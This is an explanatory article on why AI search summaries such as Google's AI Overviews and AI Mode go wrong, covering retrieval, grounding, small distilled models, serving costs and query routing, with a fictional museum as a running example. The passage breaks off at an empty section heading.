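# Errors in the AI summaries that search engines write with small, cheap models

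## How a search engine writes an AI summary, and the ways it can be wrong

An AI search summary is a short text that a language model writes in answer to a query. The search engine shows it on the results page, usually above the ordinary links. Older search engines ranked web pages and left the reading to the user. A summary can save users time by replacing some of that reading, but if it is wrong, they see a false statement at the top of the page.

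Google's version, AI Overviews, has the largest audience. Users can scroll past an Overview but cannot turn the feature off, according to *Google Search*, a review of the product's risks to children by the American non-profit Common Sense Media. Google also runs AI Mode, a conversational page inside Search that gives longer answers and takes follow-up questions. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), reported in *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026 and AI Mode more than 1 billion. Since Overviews appear by default, the larger figure presumably includes many people who did not intend to consult an AI. By July Google had joined the two products into what Pichai (2026), in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, described as a single search experience, and a reader can now continue from an Overview into AI Mode.

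Other search engines also write AI summaries. Bing offers them under Microsoft's Copilot name, and Brave Search and DuckDuckGo write short AI answers. Services such as Perplexity and ChatGPT's search function put the written answer first and give the links as footnotes.

### The language model

A language model is a program that continues a passage of text one token at a time. A token is a chunk of text, often several letters long; "lighthouse" might be one token or two. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. The choice usually involves some chance, which is one reason the same question can get different answers. Common Sense Media's testers saw this happen from one search to the next when they ran 2,624 interactions with Google's two features between May and July 2026.

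The probabilities come from the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training text well. Most current models have billions of them. Anything a model can recall without looking it up is stored in these parameters, and this is what people mean here by the model's "memory". The parameters don't contain a list of facts that an engineer could open and correct.

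Developers release models in tiers. A large model has more parameters and needs more computing for each token, so it costs more and tends to answer more slowly, which is why search engines favour small ones. For several generations Google called its large Gemini models Pro and its cheaper ones Flash and Flash-Lite, but the Gemini 4 models of autumn 2026 are named after chemical elements. Developers often make a small model by distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger one. The small model learns from text that the larger model has written, or from the larger model's full set of probabilities for each next token, and either can teach it more than the same amount of raw web text would. Distillation can give the small model much of the larger model's skill, but it does not increase the number of parameters.

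A model is called "small" relative to its contemporaries, so the label dates quickly. In May 2026 Pichai reported that the new Gemini 3.5 Flash did better on almost all benchmarks than Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier model from the large tier, and produced tokens four times as fast as other leading models. In November, *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented a newer model as fast and cost-efficient. By Google's figures, Gemini 4 Hydrogen completes tasks 2.5 times faster than the preceding fast model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. It also outscores the more powerful Gemini 4 Argon on one broad index of ability, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Оновлення пошуку Google обіцяє кращі відповіді на найскладніші запитання* (Сизов, 2026). But such an index averages over many tasks, so a small model can match a large one on it and still hold fewer obscure facts, which matters because people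 ask search engines many obscure questions.

### From query to summary

Suppose someone types "what time does the Port Ellery lighthouse museum close on winter Sundays". (The museum is invented.)

The engine has to decide whether to show a summary at all. Google's own account, *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), states in general terms that an Overview should appear when it adds something to the ordinary results and the system has high confidence in its quality. Google tries to keep Overviews off explicit, dangerous and highly sensitive topics, and may withhold them for breaking news. It also tries to withhold them when the web has little good information on a subject, which search engineers call a data void.

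Google does not publish the thresholds, so outsiders have to find them by experiment. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) sent Google 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got an Overview for 13.7% of them. Queries that opened with a question word or a verb such as "is" or "can" produced an Overview 64.7% of the time, compared with 9.5% for all others. For queries that began with "what", like the one about the museum, the rate was 60.6%. The 13.7% rate is a poor guide to Google searches in general, because more than half of the trending queries were about sport, where Overviews were fairly rare. Common Sense Media says that Overviews appear on most American queries but gives no count. Both claims could perhaps be true of different mixtures of queries.

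If the engine decides to write a summary, it then finds web pages relevant to the query and takes text from them, a step called retrieval. Google often splits the query into several searches and runs them at once, a technique it calls query fan-out. *Google brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search with smarter answers* (Sood, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who can now ask in one question for a laptop that is light, has a long battery life and can edit video. For the museum query, the system might search separately for the opening hours, the winter timetable and the museum's own site. Robby Stein, who runs the product side of Google Search, says in Newsroom America's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Hydrogen to Search Worldwide* (2026) that the November 2026 model improved this step. So the model may be involved before it starts writing the answer, and a weak model could make the answer worse by choosing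 the wrong searches.

Retrieval uses Google's ordinary ranking systems and its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things. It can also select pages from outside the top ten results. Xu and colleagues counted a median of eight cited pages per Overview, and 29.8% of the cited domains did not appear on the first page of results for the same query.

The system then puts extracts from the pages into the model's input, next to the query, and the model writes its answer as a continuation of this text. Tying the answer to the retrieved text is called grounding. It works fairly well because an extract that reads "Sundays, November to March: closes 4 p.m." makes "4" by far the most probable token when the answer needs an hour. But the model's parameters still influence the choice of every token. Developers train models to rely on the extracts. For AI Mode, Google says it uses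 reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some outputs over others, to favour statements that are likely to be accurate and that the inputs support.

Last, the engine displays the text with links to the pages it cites, which readers can use to check its claims. A claim can have a link even if no one has checked it.

### Five kinds of failure

A false sentence can get in at any of these steps. Suppose the museum in fact closes at 4 p.m. on winter Sundays.

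- The system misreads the query. It takes the question to be about a different museum in the same town and answers: "The Port Ellery Maritime Museum closes at 6 p.m."
- The source is wrong. A tourist site still lists last year's hours, and the summary repeats them faithfully: "The museum closes at 5 p.m. on winter Sundays."
- The model misreads a good source. The museum's page gives 3.30 for last entry and 4 for closing, and the summary runs: "The museum closes at 3.30 p.m."
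- The model fills a gap from memory. None of the retrieved pages gives Sunday hours, and the model supplies a common closing time for museums: "The museum closes at 5 p.m. on winter Sundays."
- The model miscounts. A user asks how many days a week the museum opens, the page lists Tuesday, Thursday, Friday, Saturday and Sunday, and the answer comes out as "four".

Google acknowledges most of these problems. It warns that AI Mode may misinterpret web content or miss context, may in rare cases present inaccurate information confidently, and still makes mathematical errors. It adds that the wording of a question can affect the result, so asking why an iguana is a good pet may bring a different answer from asking why it isn't.

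A search engine can misread even a plainly worded query. Common Sense Media's testers searched for extreme weight-loss tips from a child's account and then asked about a red mark on their knuckles. AI Overviews, which writes a fresh response to each search, listed contact dermatitis and eczema. AI Mode, which carries context from one question to the next, connected the mark with the earlier searches, identified it as a sign of habitual vomiting and urged emergency care. The Overview's answer might have been sound for someone else, but it didn't take the earlier searches into account. Whether a summary can do so depends on how Google built the product as well as on the model inside it.

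Two of the invented summaries above are identical. One came from an out-of-date listing and the other from the model's parameters, and a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell which. Real cases have the same problem. Both of Google's features at times sent Common Sense Media's testers to an eating-disorder helpline that went out of service in 2023. The number may have come from an old web page, or from training text older than the closure. The fix depends on the source of the error. A larger model would probably repeat the out-of-date listing too, unless it detected a conflict with another page. It might well do better where the error comes from information missing from the parameters or from misreading a page.

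### Wrong answers and unsupported claims

People who measure these errors ask two separate questions, and reports about AI search often run them together. A wrong answer is false, whatever its sources contain. An unsupported claim is one that the cited pages do not back, and it may still be true. The museum gives an example of every combination:

| | A cited page backs the claim | No cited page backs the claim |
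|---|---|---|
| True | "Closes at 4", citing the museum's current timetable | "Closes at 4", citing only a history of the lighthouse |
| False | "Closes at 5", citing the out-of-date tourist listing | "Closes at 5", citing only a history of the lighthouse |

To measure how well the cited pages support each Overview, Xu and colleagues had a language model split it into single factual claims, compare each claim with the text of those pages, and assign one of five labels. The labels "clear", for direct support, and "vague", for support that requires some inference, count as consistent. One claim labeled "vague" gave a finishing time for the 2026 Oscars that the sources reported only for the year before. The other three labels count as inconsistent. A claim is "ambiguous" if the cited pages contradict one another, as they did over whether the film *Good Grief* came out in 2023 or 2024. It is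 "incorrect" if a cited page contradicts it. One Overview described the crewed Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but the source described a loop around the Moon without entering orbit. A claim is "omitted" if no cited page addresses it, like the claim that the ticket seller AXS had tickets for the Coachella festival.

The AXS claim could easily be true. The researchers' procedure can't settle that because it only compares claims with pages, and for the same reason it would pass the out-of-date closing time as clear. A test that compares answers with known facts would miss bad citations instead. It would give full marks to a correct closing time even if a reader who clicked the link couldn't confirm it.

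Some writers use "hallucination" for any false statement by a model, some for any statement missing from the sources, and others only for outright invention. Google has said that Overviews generally do not hallucinate in the way other AI products might, but this claim is hard to test without knowing which meaning Google intends.

### Which model wrote the summary

Knowing which model wrote a given summary would help determine how much of the error comes from using a small model, but Google only partly discloses this.

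Google has been fairly open about which models it uses in AI Mode. PPC Land reported that Google made Gemini 3 Flash the worldwide default at the end of 2025 and replaced it with Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026. Gemini 4 Hydrogen has been the default since 12 November, according to *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* (Southern, 2026). Paying subscribers have also been able to use Gemini 4 Neon since 3 December, according to *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers* (Schwartz, 2026), so the model can vary by user.

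It is less clear which model writes AI Overviews. When Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, Google used a router, a program that sorts queries by difficulty, to send it only the hardest Overview questions, according to Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews*. In January 2026 Gemini 3 became the default for Overviews everywhere. 9to5Google's *Google AI Overviews get Gemini 3 upgrade, seamless AI Mode transfer* (2026) identifies the new default only as "Gemini 3", without a tier, although the Gemini 3 family included both Flash and Pro. Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Powering Google AI Overviews Globally* (2026) reports that a week earlier Google had begun using Gemini 3 Pro for some complex Overview queries from paying subscribers. Southern reported that Hydrogen now takes the hardest Overview questions, which leaves open what answers the easier ones.

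This limits what an audit can establish about model size. Xu and colleagues collected their Overviews in March and April 2026 with a fresh browser profile for every search, so they probably did not see the answers reserved for subscribers. The default at the time was "Gemini 3", but their data cannot show whether that meant Flash, Pro or a mixture of the two.

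## Choosing a model cheap and fast enough for billions of searches

Google has not said which model writes most of its Overviews, but there are practical reasons to use a small one. A search engine has to write an enormous number of summaries, each almost instantly and for less than the search earns.

### Load and waiting time

In March 2025 Google said it handled more than five trillion searches a year, an average of about 159,000 a second. Xu and colleagues found that 13.7% of trending queries got a summary. If the same share of all searches did, Google would produce 685 billion summaries a year, or about 22,000 a second. At 250 tokens each, its computers would have to write 5.4 million tokens every second, and more at busy hours.

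In Latent Space's February 2026 podcast interview *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier*, Jeff Dean, Google's chief AI scientist, put queries per second first in his list of things an engineer must know before designing a search system. He advises building for growth of five or ten times but not a hundred, because a hundredfold change usually calls for a different design. His interviewer recalled an old Google estimate that the company would have needed twice as many processors if every user had talked to a voice model for three minutes a day.

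The model also has to be fast, because the user is waiting for the summary. Google's cheapest recent model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, writes 350 tokens a second, according to a Google figure quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Using Latest Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026). At that speed a 250-token summary takes 0.7 seconds, and a model a quarter as fast would take 2.9 seconds. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a thousand tokens of it would add 2.9 seconds on Flash-Lite and more than 11 on the slower model. The search engine can show the ordinary links first and display the summary as the model writes it, but some users will click on something else while they wait.

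Making answers cheaper can also make them slower. A chip has to fetch each of the model's parameters from memory before multiplying by it. In Dean's rough figures, fetching a parameter from the far side of the chip can take 1,000 picojoules of energy, while the multiplication takes less than one. A chip that handles one query at a time therefore spends nearly all its energy on fetching. If it processes 256 queries together, which is called batching, it can use each fetched parameter 256 times, so fetching takes about 4 picojoules per multiplication. Dean said that a batch of one would be ideal for speed but would waste a lot of energy and computing.

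A small model has fewer parameters to fetch. If it is small enough, engineers can spread it over 16 or 64 chips and keep all of it in the chips' fastest memory, which improves speed and throughput. Other methods, such as speculative decoding, help models of any size. In speculative decoding, a process that needs little compute predicts perhaps eight tokens ahead, and the main model checks all eight in one pass. If it accepts five or six, each fetch of the parameters produces about five times as much text.

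### What one summary costs

Suppose that the system gives the model 4,500 tokens to read: eight extracts of 500 tokens each, plus 500 for the question and the instructions. The model writes 250 tokens, or somewhat under 200 words. Google Cloud, which sells Google's models to outside developers, charges $0.30 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million written for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Reading then costs 4,500 × $0.30 / 1,000,000 = $0.00135, and writing costs 250 × $2.50 / 1,000,000 = $0.000625. The summary costs just under a fifth of a cent. The same calculation for other models, at standard prices for December 2026, gives:

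| Model | Price per million tokens, read / written | One summary | 685 billion summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 / $2.50 | $0.0020 | $1.4 billion |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 / $7.50 | $0.0086 | $5.9 billion |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $1.50 / $9 | $0.0090 | $6.2 billion |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 / $12 | $0.0120 | $8.2 billion |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 / $15 | $0.0173 | $11.8 billion |
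| Gemini 4 Carbon or Argon | $4 / $20 | $0.0230 | $15.8 billion |

"Google uses a fast model" could refer to models with very different prices. Hydrogen and 3.5 Flash both count as fast and cheap, but they cost more than four times as much as Flash-Lite, and their prices are closer to Pro's.

Reading the input accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of a Flash-Lite summary and three-quarters of the cost of a Pro summary. Halving the length of the eight extracts would cut the Flash-Lite cost by 30%. A provider trying to save money might therefore give the model less of each page, which could cause errors that a reader would blame on the model.

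Reasoning would change the costs in the table more than anything else, because Google charges for reasoning tokens at the same rate as answer tokens. A thousand reasoning tokens would raise the cost of a summary from $0.002 to $0.0045 with Flash-Lite and from $0.012 to $0.024 with 3.1 Pro. A small model that reasons at length can cost more than a larger one that answers without reasoning.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in about $198 billion from Search and related services in 2024, or about 4 cents for each of five trillion searches. A Flash-Lite summary would cost 5% of that average, and a 3.1 Pro summary 30%. A question about a museum's closing time probably brings in much less than a search for car insurance, so on many factual questions a 3.1 Pro summary could cost more than the search brings in.

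The total looks less alarming because most searches in this example get no summary. Writing every summary with 3.1 Pro would cost about 4% of the $198 billion in revenue. But the 13.7% share of searches with a summary may well be too low for Google searches as a whole. If half of all searches got one, the summaries would cost $4.9 billion a year with Flash-Lite, or $30 billion with Pro, which is 15% of that revenue.

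Google's own costs are almost certainly lower than its list prices, which have to cover a profit, and its discounts suggest how much lower they could be. Google Cloud halves the price for customers who can wait for their answers, and text that the system has already processed and stored costs a tenth of the normal reading price on Flash-Lite and a twentieth on Hydrogen. A search engine sends much the same instructions with every query, so it could store those, and it could reuse whole summaries for popular queries. Google also designs its own chips, which may lower its costs further. But a search engine can't make its users wait for the half-price service, and the table leaves out the cost of splitting the query and finding the pages. The ratios between models are probably a better guide than the dollar amounts, provided that Google's profit margin is similar on each.

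For a company that has to buy its search results, the choice of model affects the cost much less. Google Cloud charges outside developers $14 per 1,000 searches after a free allowance, and doesn't charge for reading the text those searches return. A summary that uses one search costs about 1.5 cents with Flash-Lite and 1.8 cents with 3.1 Pro, including the charge for 500 tokens of question and instructions. The larger model adds about 22% to the company's cost per summary, whereas it would multiply the token bill in the table by six.

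### What has happened to costs since 2023

When chatbots first threatened Google's business, the cost of answering searches with a language model looked like a serious obstacle. In February 2023 Alphabet's chairman, John Hennessy, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model probably cost ten times as much as an ordinary search. Reuters also reported a Morgan Stanley estimate that answering half of Google's queries with 50-word AI texts could add $6 billion to its yearly expenses. The bank assumed 3.3 trillion searches, so each AI answer would cost about a third of a cent. At Flash-Lite's current list price, it costs a fifth of a cent to read eight extracts and write an answer nearly four times as long.

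The list prices of the cheapest models have nevertheless gone up, even where the tier's name has stayed the same. Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026), a price guide from a company that sells routing software, lists the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.40 per million output tokens. The example summary would cost $0.00055 at those prices, just over a quarter of its cost on 3.5 Flash-Lite. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite has the same price as the older 2.5 Flash, and Google planned to redirect requests for 2.5 Flash to the newer model from December 2026.

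The price of a given level of ability has fallen. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of programming tasks, 3.5 Flash-Lite scores 54.2%, while the more expensive Gemini 3 Flash scores 49.6%. Google's own costs have dropped faster than its price list suggests. In February 2026 Pichai told investors that the company had cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% during 2025. Google could have used such savings to put larger models into Search or to write more summaries with small ones, but we can't tell from the 78% figure how it divided them.

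### Dean's reasons for using Flash

Dean said in the interview that Google wants two lines of models. It needs frontier models for deep reasoning and complicated mathematics, but these are "a bit slower and a bit more expensive" than people would like for many other uses. Flash is for those other uses, and he said Google was using it more in its search products. The transcript garbles the names of these products, but Search Engine Journal took them to be AI Mode and AI Overviews.

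Dean called latency, the time a user waits, "pretty important" for models in general. The trade paper also reported that he had called it the critical constraint for running AI in Search, which somewhat overstates his remark. His example was a programmer who used to ask for a short loop of code and now wants a whole software package. A search summary is short by comparison, so his argument applies more directly to AI Mode, where the answers are longer and the model may run many searches, than to a 250-token Overview.

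Dean gave most of the credit for Flash's quality to distillation, a technique he developed with Geoffrey Hinton and Oriol Vinyals more than a decade ago. They were working with a collection of 300 million images and got better results by training about 50 specialist models, such as one for mammals and another for indoor scenes, and combining their answers. But running 50 models for every image was impractical, so they trained a single model to reproduce the combined answers. Today the smaller model usually learns from one very large model instead of 50 specialists.

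The small model learns more this way because its training includes the large model's uncertainty. A web page about a museum might continue "closes at" with "5". The large model might give "5" a probability of 50%, "4" a probability of 30% and "6" most of the rest. The small model learns from these probabilities that all three are plausible closing times, while the page alone would provide only one. Dean said that this extra information makes it worthwhile to train on the same data many times. By his account, the new Flash has been as good as the previous Pro or better for several generations. The method still requires an expensive large model, so a company can't save money by building only the small one.

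Dean then argued that a model should not use "precious parameter space" to store obscure facts that it could look up. It should store the rough length of the Golden Gate Bridge, because that indicates how long bridges are, but it can retrieve the length of a tiny bridge in some remote place. That leaves more parameters for skills that help with many questions.

This argument works well for a search engine, which already has an index of the web, but Dean said in the same answer that a bigger model can hold more knowledge of the world. The small model loses little by not remembering the museum's hours if retrieval finds the timetable. It has less knowledge to use when no page gives them, although a large model's memory of a small museum's hours may well be out of date. General knowledge also helps a model detect errors in its sources. A model that has learned roughly when museums close is more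 likely to discount a page that misprints a closing time as 4 a.m.

In Dean's sketch of a future search system, light models would pick out perhaps 30,000 candidate documents, somewhat better ones would narrow these to 117, and the model that finally reads the 117 "might be your most capable model". He was describing a possibility, not Google's current product. Still, his case for cheap models is strongest for sorting through pages, and a search engine built this way could save money on that step while using a larger model to write the answer.

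One of the interviewers, Alessio Fanelli, asked whether Flash would soon be good enough for nearly everything most people want. Dean replied that this would be true only if people kept asking for the same things, but in his experience they ask for more as models improve. Google encourages this in Search by inviting longer and more complex questions with each upgrade. Better small models may therefore bring harder queries, so the share of wrong answers might not fall as fast as benchmark scores rise.

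### The models Google has put into Search

Google used to say little about the models behind its summaries. A 2025 Google explainer describes the model behind AI Overviews only as "a customized Gemini model." AI Mode began with Gemini 2.0, according to Search Engine Journal. Whitwam's *AI Overviews gets upgraded to Gemini 3* (2026) reports that Overviews relied mostly on the Gemini 2.5 family until January 2026. Google sometimes changed models without naming the new one. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode Model Updated* (2025) covers one such upgrade in late August 2025. Google executives praised it for better answers to science questions but did not say whether it was a new version of Gemini.

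When Gemini 3 came out in November 2025, Google said it would soon send the hardest questions in both AI Mode and AI Overviews to the new model, starting with subscribers, and keep faster models for simpler tasks. Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Now Powering Google AI Mode For Some Queries, Automatically* (2025) reports that Nick Fox, a senior vice president, then announced that routing to Gemini 3 Pro had begun for the toughest AI Mode questions. Some people thought the plan meant that a hard query would move the user from ordinary Search into AI Mode. Search Engine Land's *Google Search to route complex queries to Gemini 3* reports that Google denied this and said the routing changes the model but keeps the user on the same page.

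Google's January 2026 announcement about Overviews, *Just ask anything*, did not name a tier of Gemini 3. Whitwam wrote that a simple query might get something like Gemini 3 Flash with little reasoning, while a paying subscriber's complex query might go to Gemini 3 Pro. Google had confirmed the part about subscribers a week earlier, but Whitwam inferred the part about Flash. Dean's remark the next month is consistent with that inference.

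Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite joined Google Search in July 2026, and the evidence about what it does there is also mixed. Google wrote that the model was "rolling out in Google Search", and Rajan Patel, of Google's search division, confirmed that Search would route some queries to it. Search Engine Roundtable said it was probably also writing AI Overviews and AI Mode answers, but labelled this an assumption. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* (2026), lists search among the model's suitable uses, but that is advice to customers and doesn't establish how Google uses it. Patel praised the model for understanding conversational questions, which might suggest that it is used more for follow-up questions than for single Overviews.

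Paying subscribers got Gemini 4 first. They could choose the powerful Argon model in AI Mode from 13 October (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search's AI Mode Gains Gemini 4 Argon*) and Carbon by 10 November (Schwartz, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon Now In Google Search AI Mode*). Two days later, everyone got Hydrogen. Owen (2026), in *What Gemini 4 Hydrogen means for your Google searches*, quotes Stein confirming that Google also uses Hydrogen for the hardest Overview questions.

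Лазовский, in *Google выпустила Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, shows the picture Google used to illustrate the change, which compares Hydrogen's search results with those of Gemini 3.5 Flash. This suggests that Search had skipped Flash 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8, which Google sold to developers in the meantime. The article also reports Google's claim that Hydrogen invents fewer than a fifth as many statements as 3.8 Flash. The two will have the same list price from January, so Google may have removed many errors without paying for a larger tier. But Owen points out that Google published no accuracy figures for Search itself.

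Google sends even the hardest Overview questions to Hydrogen, a fast model. As of early December 2026, nobody outside Google knows which model writes the other Overviews, but 3.5 Flash-Lite is a reasonable guess. Google has confirmed Argon, Carbon and Neon only as options for subscribers in AI Mode.

### Sending hard questions to a larger model

Routing lets a search engine pay for a better model only where it expects one to help. Suppose that one query in ten is hard. The small model, at Flash-Lite's price, gets 5% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones wrong. The large model, at 3.1 Pro's price, gets 4% and 20% wrong. These error rates are invented to make the arithmetic clear. With 685 billion summaries a year, the results are:

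| Who answers | Cost per year | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small model answers everything | $1.4 billion | 8.5% |
| Large model answers everything | $8.2 billion | 5.6% |
| Large model gets 10%, all of them hard | $2.0 billion | 6.5% |
| Large model gets 10%, only half of them hard | $2.0 billion | 7.45% |
| Large model gets 10%, chosen at random | $2.0 billion | 8.2% |

A perfect router gets about two-thirds of the large model's benefit for a tenth of the extra cost. If half of its choices are wrong, the bill stays the same but the benefit falls by almost half, because the router sends easy questions to the large model and hard ones to the small model. Routing at random achieves almost nothing. Each percentage point of error is 6.85 billion wrong summaries a year, so the quality of the router can matter as much as the quality of either model. If the larger model were Hydrogen, the yearly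 bill would be $1.8 billion.

The router itself has to be very cheap and fast. Morph charges $0.005 to classify a request, more than twice the cost of a Flash-Lite summary, and takes about 430 milliseconds. That price may still be a bargain for a company that would otherwise send long programming jobs to an expensive model, and Morph advertises savings of 40% to 70% on a mixed workload. But a search engine needs a router that costs a tiny fraction of a cent, which probably means a simple one.

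A simple router can easily misjudge difficulty, because a question's wording often doesn't reveal it. "What time does the museum close on winter Sundays" looks easy, and it is if the search finds the museum's timetable. If the search finds only an old tourist listing and a history of the museum, the model has to recognize that the first is out of date and the second doesn't give the hours. A long question with many conditions may look hard even though a single page answers all of it. A router that sees only the query can't detect either case. One that runs after retrieval can check whether the pages agree, but the user then waits longer for the large model to start.

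The engine could instead run the small model on every question and send those it flags as difficult to the larger model. This costs slightly more, about $2.2 billion in the example, because the engine pays for both models on the tenth of questions that are hard. The users who ask those questions also wait for both models to answer. The method works only if the small model can flag the questions it can't answer correctly, which may be the task it does worst.

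Which model answers a search depends on whether the user pays as well as on how hard the question is. Google reserved Gemini 3 Pro in Overviews for paying subscribers, so two people could ask the same hard question and get answers from different models.

### How other search services chose

Google's competitors face the same trade-off and have described some of their choices, though many of the descriptions are old. Microsoft wrote in December 2024 that large language models were slow and expensive to run in Bing, and that it had trained small language models with about 100 times the throughput. It also cut the operating cost of one search feature by 57% by running the small models on faster software. That feature used the models to understand queries and choose results, so it is better evidence for using small models to sort pages than to write answers.

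Smaller search companies had to decide whether to build their own models. When Brave introduced its summaries in March 2023, it used three of its own language models for different parts of the job. DuckDuckGo launched its first AI answers the same month with models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and mostly limited them to questions that could be answered from Wikipedia. DuckDuckGo could avoid some bad web pages by using so few sources, whatever model it chose, but it answered fewer questions. Yahoo also used another company's model when it built its Scout answer engine on Anthropic's Claude in January 2026.

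Services that exist mainly to answer questions can charge some of their users, and their users may be more willing to wait, but these services have still put a lot of work into speed. In February 2025 Perplexity introduced a version of its Sonar model based on Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and ran it on special chips at 1,200 tokens a second. At that rate a 250-token answer takes about a fifth of a second, so a medium-sized model can be fast on the right hardware. OpenAI used distillation for ChatGPT search, which it launched in October 2024. It trained a version of GPT-4o partly on the outputs of o1-preview, a slower reasoning model, to give the faster model some of the slower one's skill.

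### Whether a slower or rarer answer would be better

Even if Google's best model makes fewer mistakes, there is a reasonable case against using it when that would make summaries slower or limit them to fewer searches.

Speed is part of the case for using a small model. In an experiment Google published in 2009, engineers delayed search results by 100 to 400 milliseconds, and users made 0.2% to 0.6% fewer searches. The effect of a slow summary might be smaller, because it can load above links that are already there, whereas the experiment delayed the whole results page. But a summary is meant to save time, and even an accurate one is no use to someone who has already opened the first link when it arrives.

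The $1.4 billion that pays for 685 billion Flash-Lite summaries would pay for about 113 billion from 3.1 Pro, so only about one in six of those searches would get a summary. At the invented error rates above, Flash-Lite would be wrong 8.5% of the time and 3.1 Pro 5.6%. If a missing summary does neither good nor harm, giving everyone a Flash-Lite summary is better unless a wrong summary does more than ten times as much harm as a correct one does good.

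A correct summary saves the user perhaps a minute, since the ordinary links are there without it. The harm from a wrong summary is unlikely to be ten times that benefit for a film's release date, but it could easily be a thousand times for the dose of a medicine, where an error could put someone in hospital. This supports fast summaries for everyday questions, and a better model or no summary at all for dangerous ones. A router that makes this choice would have to estimate the possible harm as well as the difficulty, because a question that looks easy can be dangerous.

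The fixed budget is also questionable. About 4% of Google's 2024 search revenue would pay for 3.1 Pro on every summary in the example, so keeping the bill at $1.4 billion would be a business decision. A shortage of chips might limit Google more than money does, at least in the short run.

A provider could also keep the small model and spend the savings on checking. Google could have Flash-Lite write six summaries for the list price of one from 3.1 Pro. It could instead have Flash-Lite write one answer and then compare each claim with the pages, or retrieve more pages before writing. Dean said in the interview that the same model can critique retrieved material if given different instructions. Such checks could catch a misread timetable, but they would help much less where all six drafts lack the same fact. Each extra pass also takes time unless the passes run in parallel.

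## Giving the model web pages to summarise, and finding where it misreads them

The search engine picks the text that the model summarises, so some errors start before the model writes anything. A larger model given the same text could easily repeat them.

### Choosing pages for a model instead of a person

Ordinary search ranking produces a list for a person, who can skip a dubious site. A model that writes a summary gets a few extracts and mostly treats them as true. A Microsoft witness made this point in the US government's antitrust case against Google. An OpenAI witness testified that quality problems with outside search providers had pushed the company to build its own index. Both testimonies appear in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2 September 2025). The court had already ruled that Google was a monopolist and was deciding, among other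 things, how much data Google should share with rivals, so the opinion contains details about AI search that Google does not normally publish.

Google describes the process more generally in a November 2026 guide for website owners, quoted in Schwartz's *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (2026). For an Overview, the system first checks that the ordinary ranked results are relevant to the query, then gives the model snippets from them.

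Because the model gets snippets, it may never receive the rest of a page. Google chooses which links to display beside a summary partly for a clear layout and a diverse set of sources. An older help page, Google's *AI features and your website*, adds that the company's models look for more supporting pages while they generate the response. So the links may leave out a page that the model used and include one that it did not.

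Query fan-out's related searches also bring in pages about neighbouring subjects. For a question about fixing a lawn full of weeds, Google lists separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. The model must then avoid mixing up the three sets of advice, such as by giving a herbicide's waiting time for a chemical-free method. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Integrates Core Search Signals Into AI Experiences* (2026), Stein said Google counts an answer that mixes up information as a "loss".

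### FastSearch and MAGIT

The court found that Google grounds its Gemini models with a proprietary system called FastSearch, which gives a model a short ranked list of web results. The court wrote that FastSearch "delivers results more quickly than Search because it retrieves fewer documents", but that its results are not as good as those from Search's full ranking.

FastSearch relies on signals from RankEmbed, a ranking model that compares meanings as well as words. Such a model turns the query and each page into lists of numbers, called embeddings, which are close together when the texts have similar meanings. It could match a query about when the Port Ellery lighthouse museum closes with a page headed "Visitor information: winter timetable", although they share few words. The court found that RankEmbed particularly helped with rare queries, and that Google trained it on a hundredth of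 the data used for earlier ranking models.

Such matching can also pick a page about the maritime museum in the same town, because its meaning is similar. Google's full ranking system can draw on other evidence, including 13 months of records of what users clicked after each query, which might move the wrong museum down the list. A faster system that uses fewer signals probably has less protection against this mistake.

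Google gives up some quality for speed with FastSearch, as it does when it chooses a small model. If FastSearch fails to fetch the timetable, replacing Flash-Lite with Argon won't retrieve it, though a more capable model might detect that it's missing and search again.

The court's finding about FastSearch covers Google's Gemini models in general, and it did not expressly find that AI Overviews use FastSearch. Elsewhere, the court describes Overviews as summaries of search results. Google's November 2026 guide also starts from ranked results. Overviews may use the full ranking for the original query and something faster for the related searches, but that's a guess.

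The opinion also describes MAGIT, "a generator model used to fine-tune the Gemini base model" so that it writes text in the format Google wants for AI Overviews. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular job. This description doesn't make it entirely clear whether MAGIT writes the Overviews or helps train the model that does. The court also wrote that Google trains MAGIT on "Search data", but the plaintiffs never explained what kind of data this was or how much difference it made.

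MAGIT makes it harder to judge Overviews by testing Google's models from outside. Someone who buys access to Flash-Lite from Google Cloud may be testing a model that is similar to the one in Search but lacks the extra training. That training might make the search version better at reading snippets, or it might only make its answers shorter and tidier.

The opinion is now 15 months old, and the retrieval system may have changed since, as the models behind Overviews have. In *Google Search gets a major upgrade with Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, Stein (2026) promised better discovery of links as well as better answers. Southern noted that Google released Hydrogen two days into a core update, a broad change to its ranking systems. Schwartz objected to the overlap because Google says its AI features are integrated with those systems. If an Overview improved that week, an outsider could not tell whether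 the new model or the new ranking caused it.

### How to trace a wrong summary
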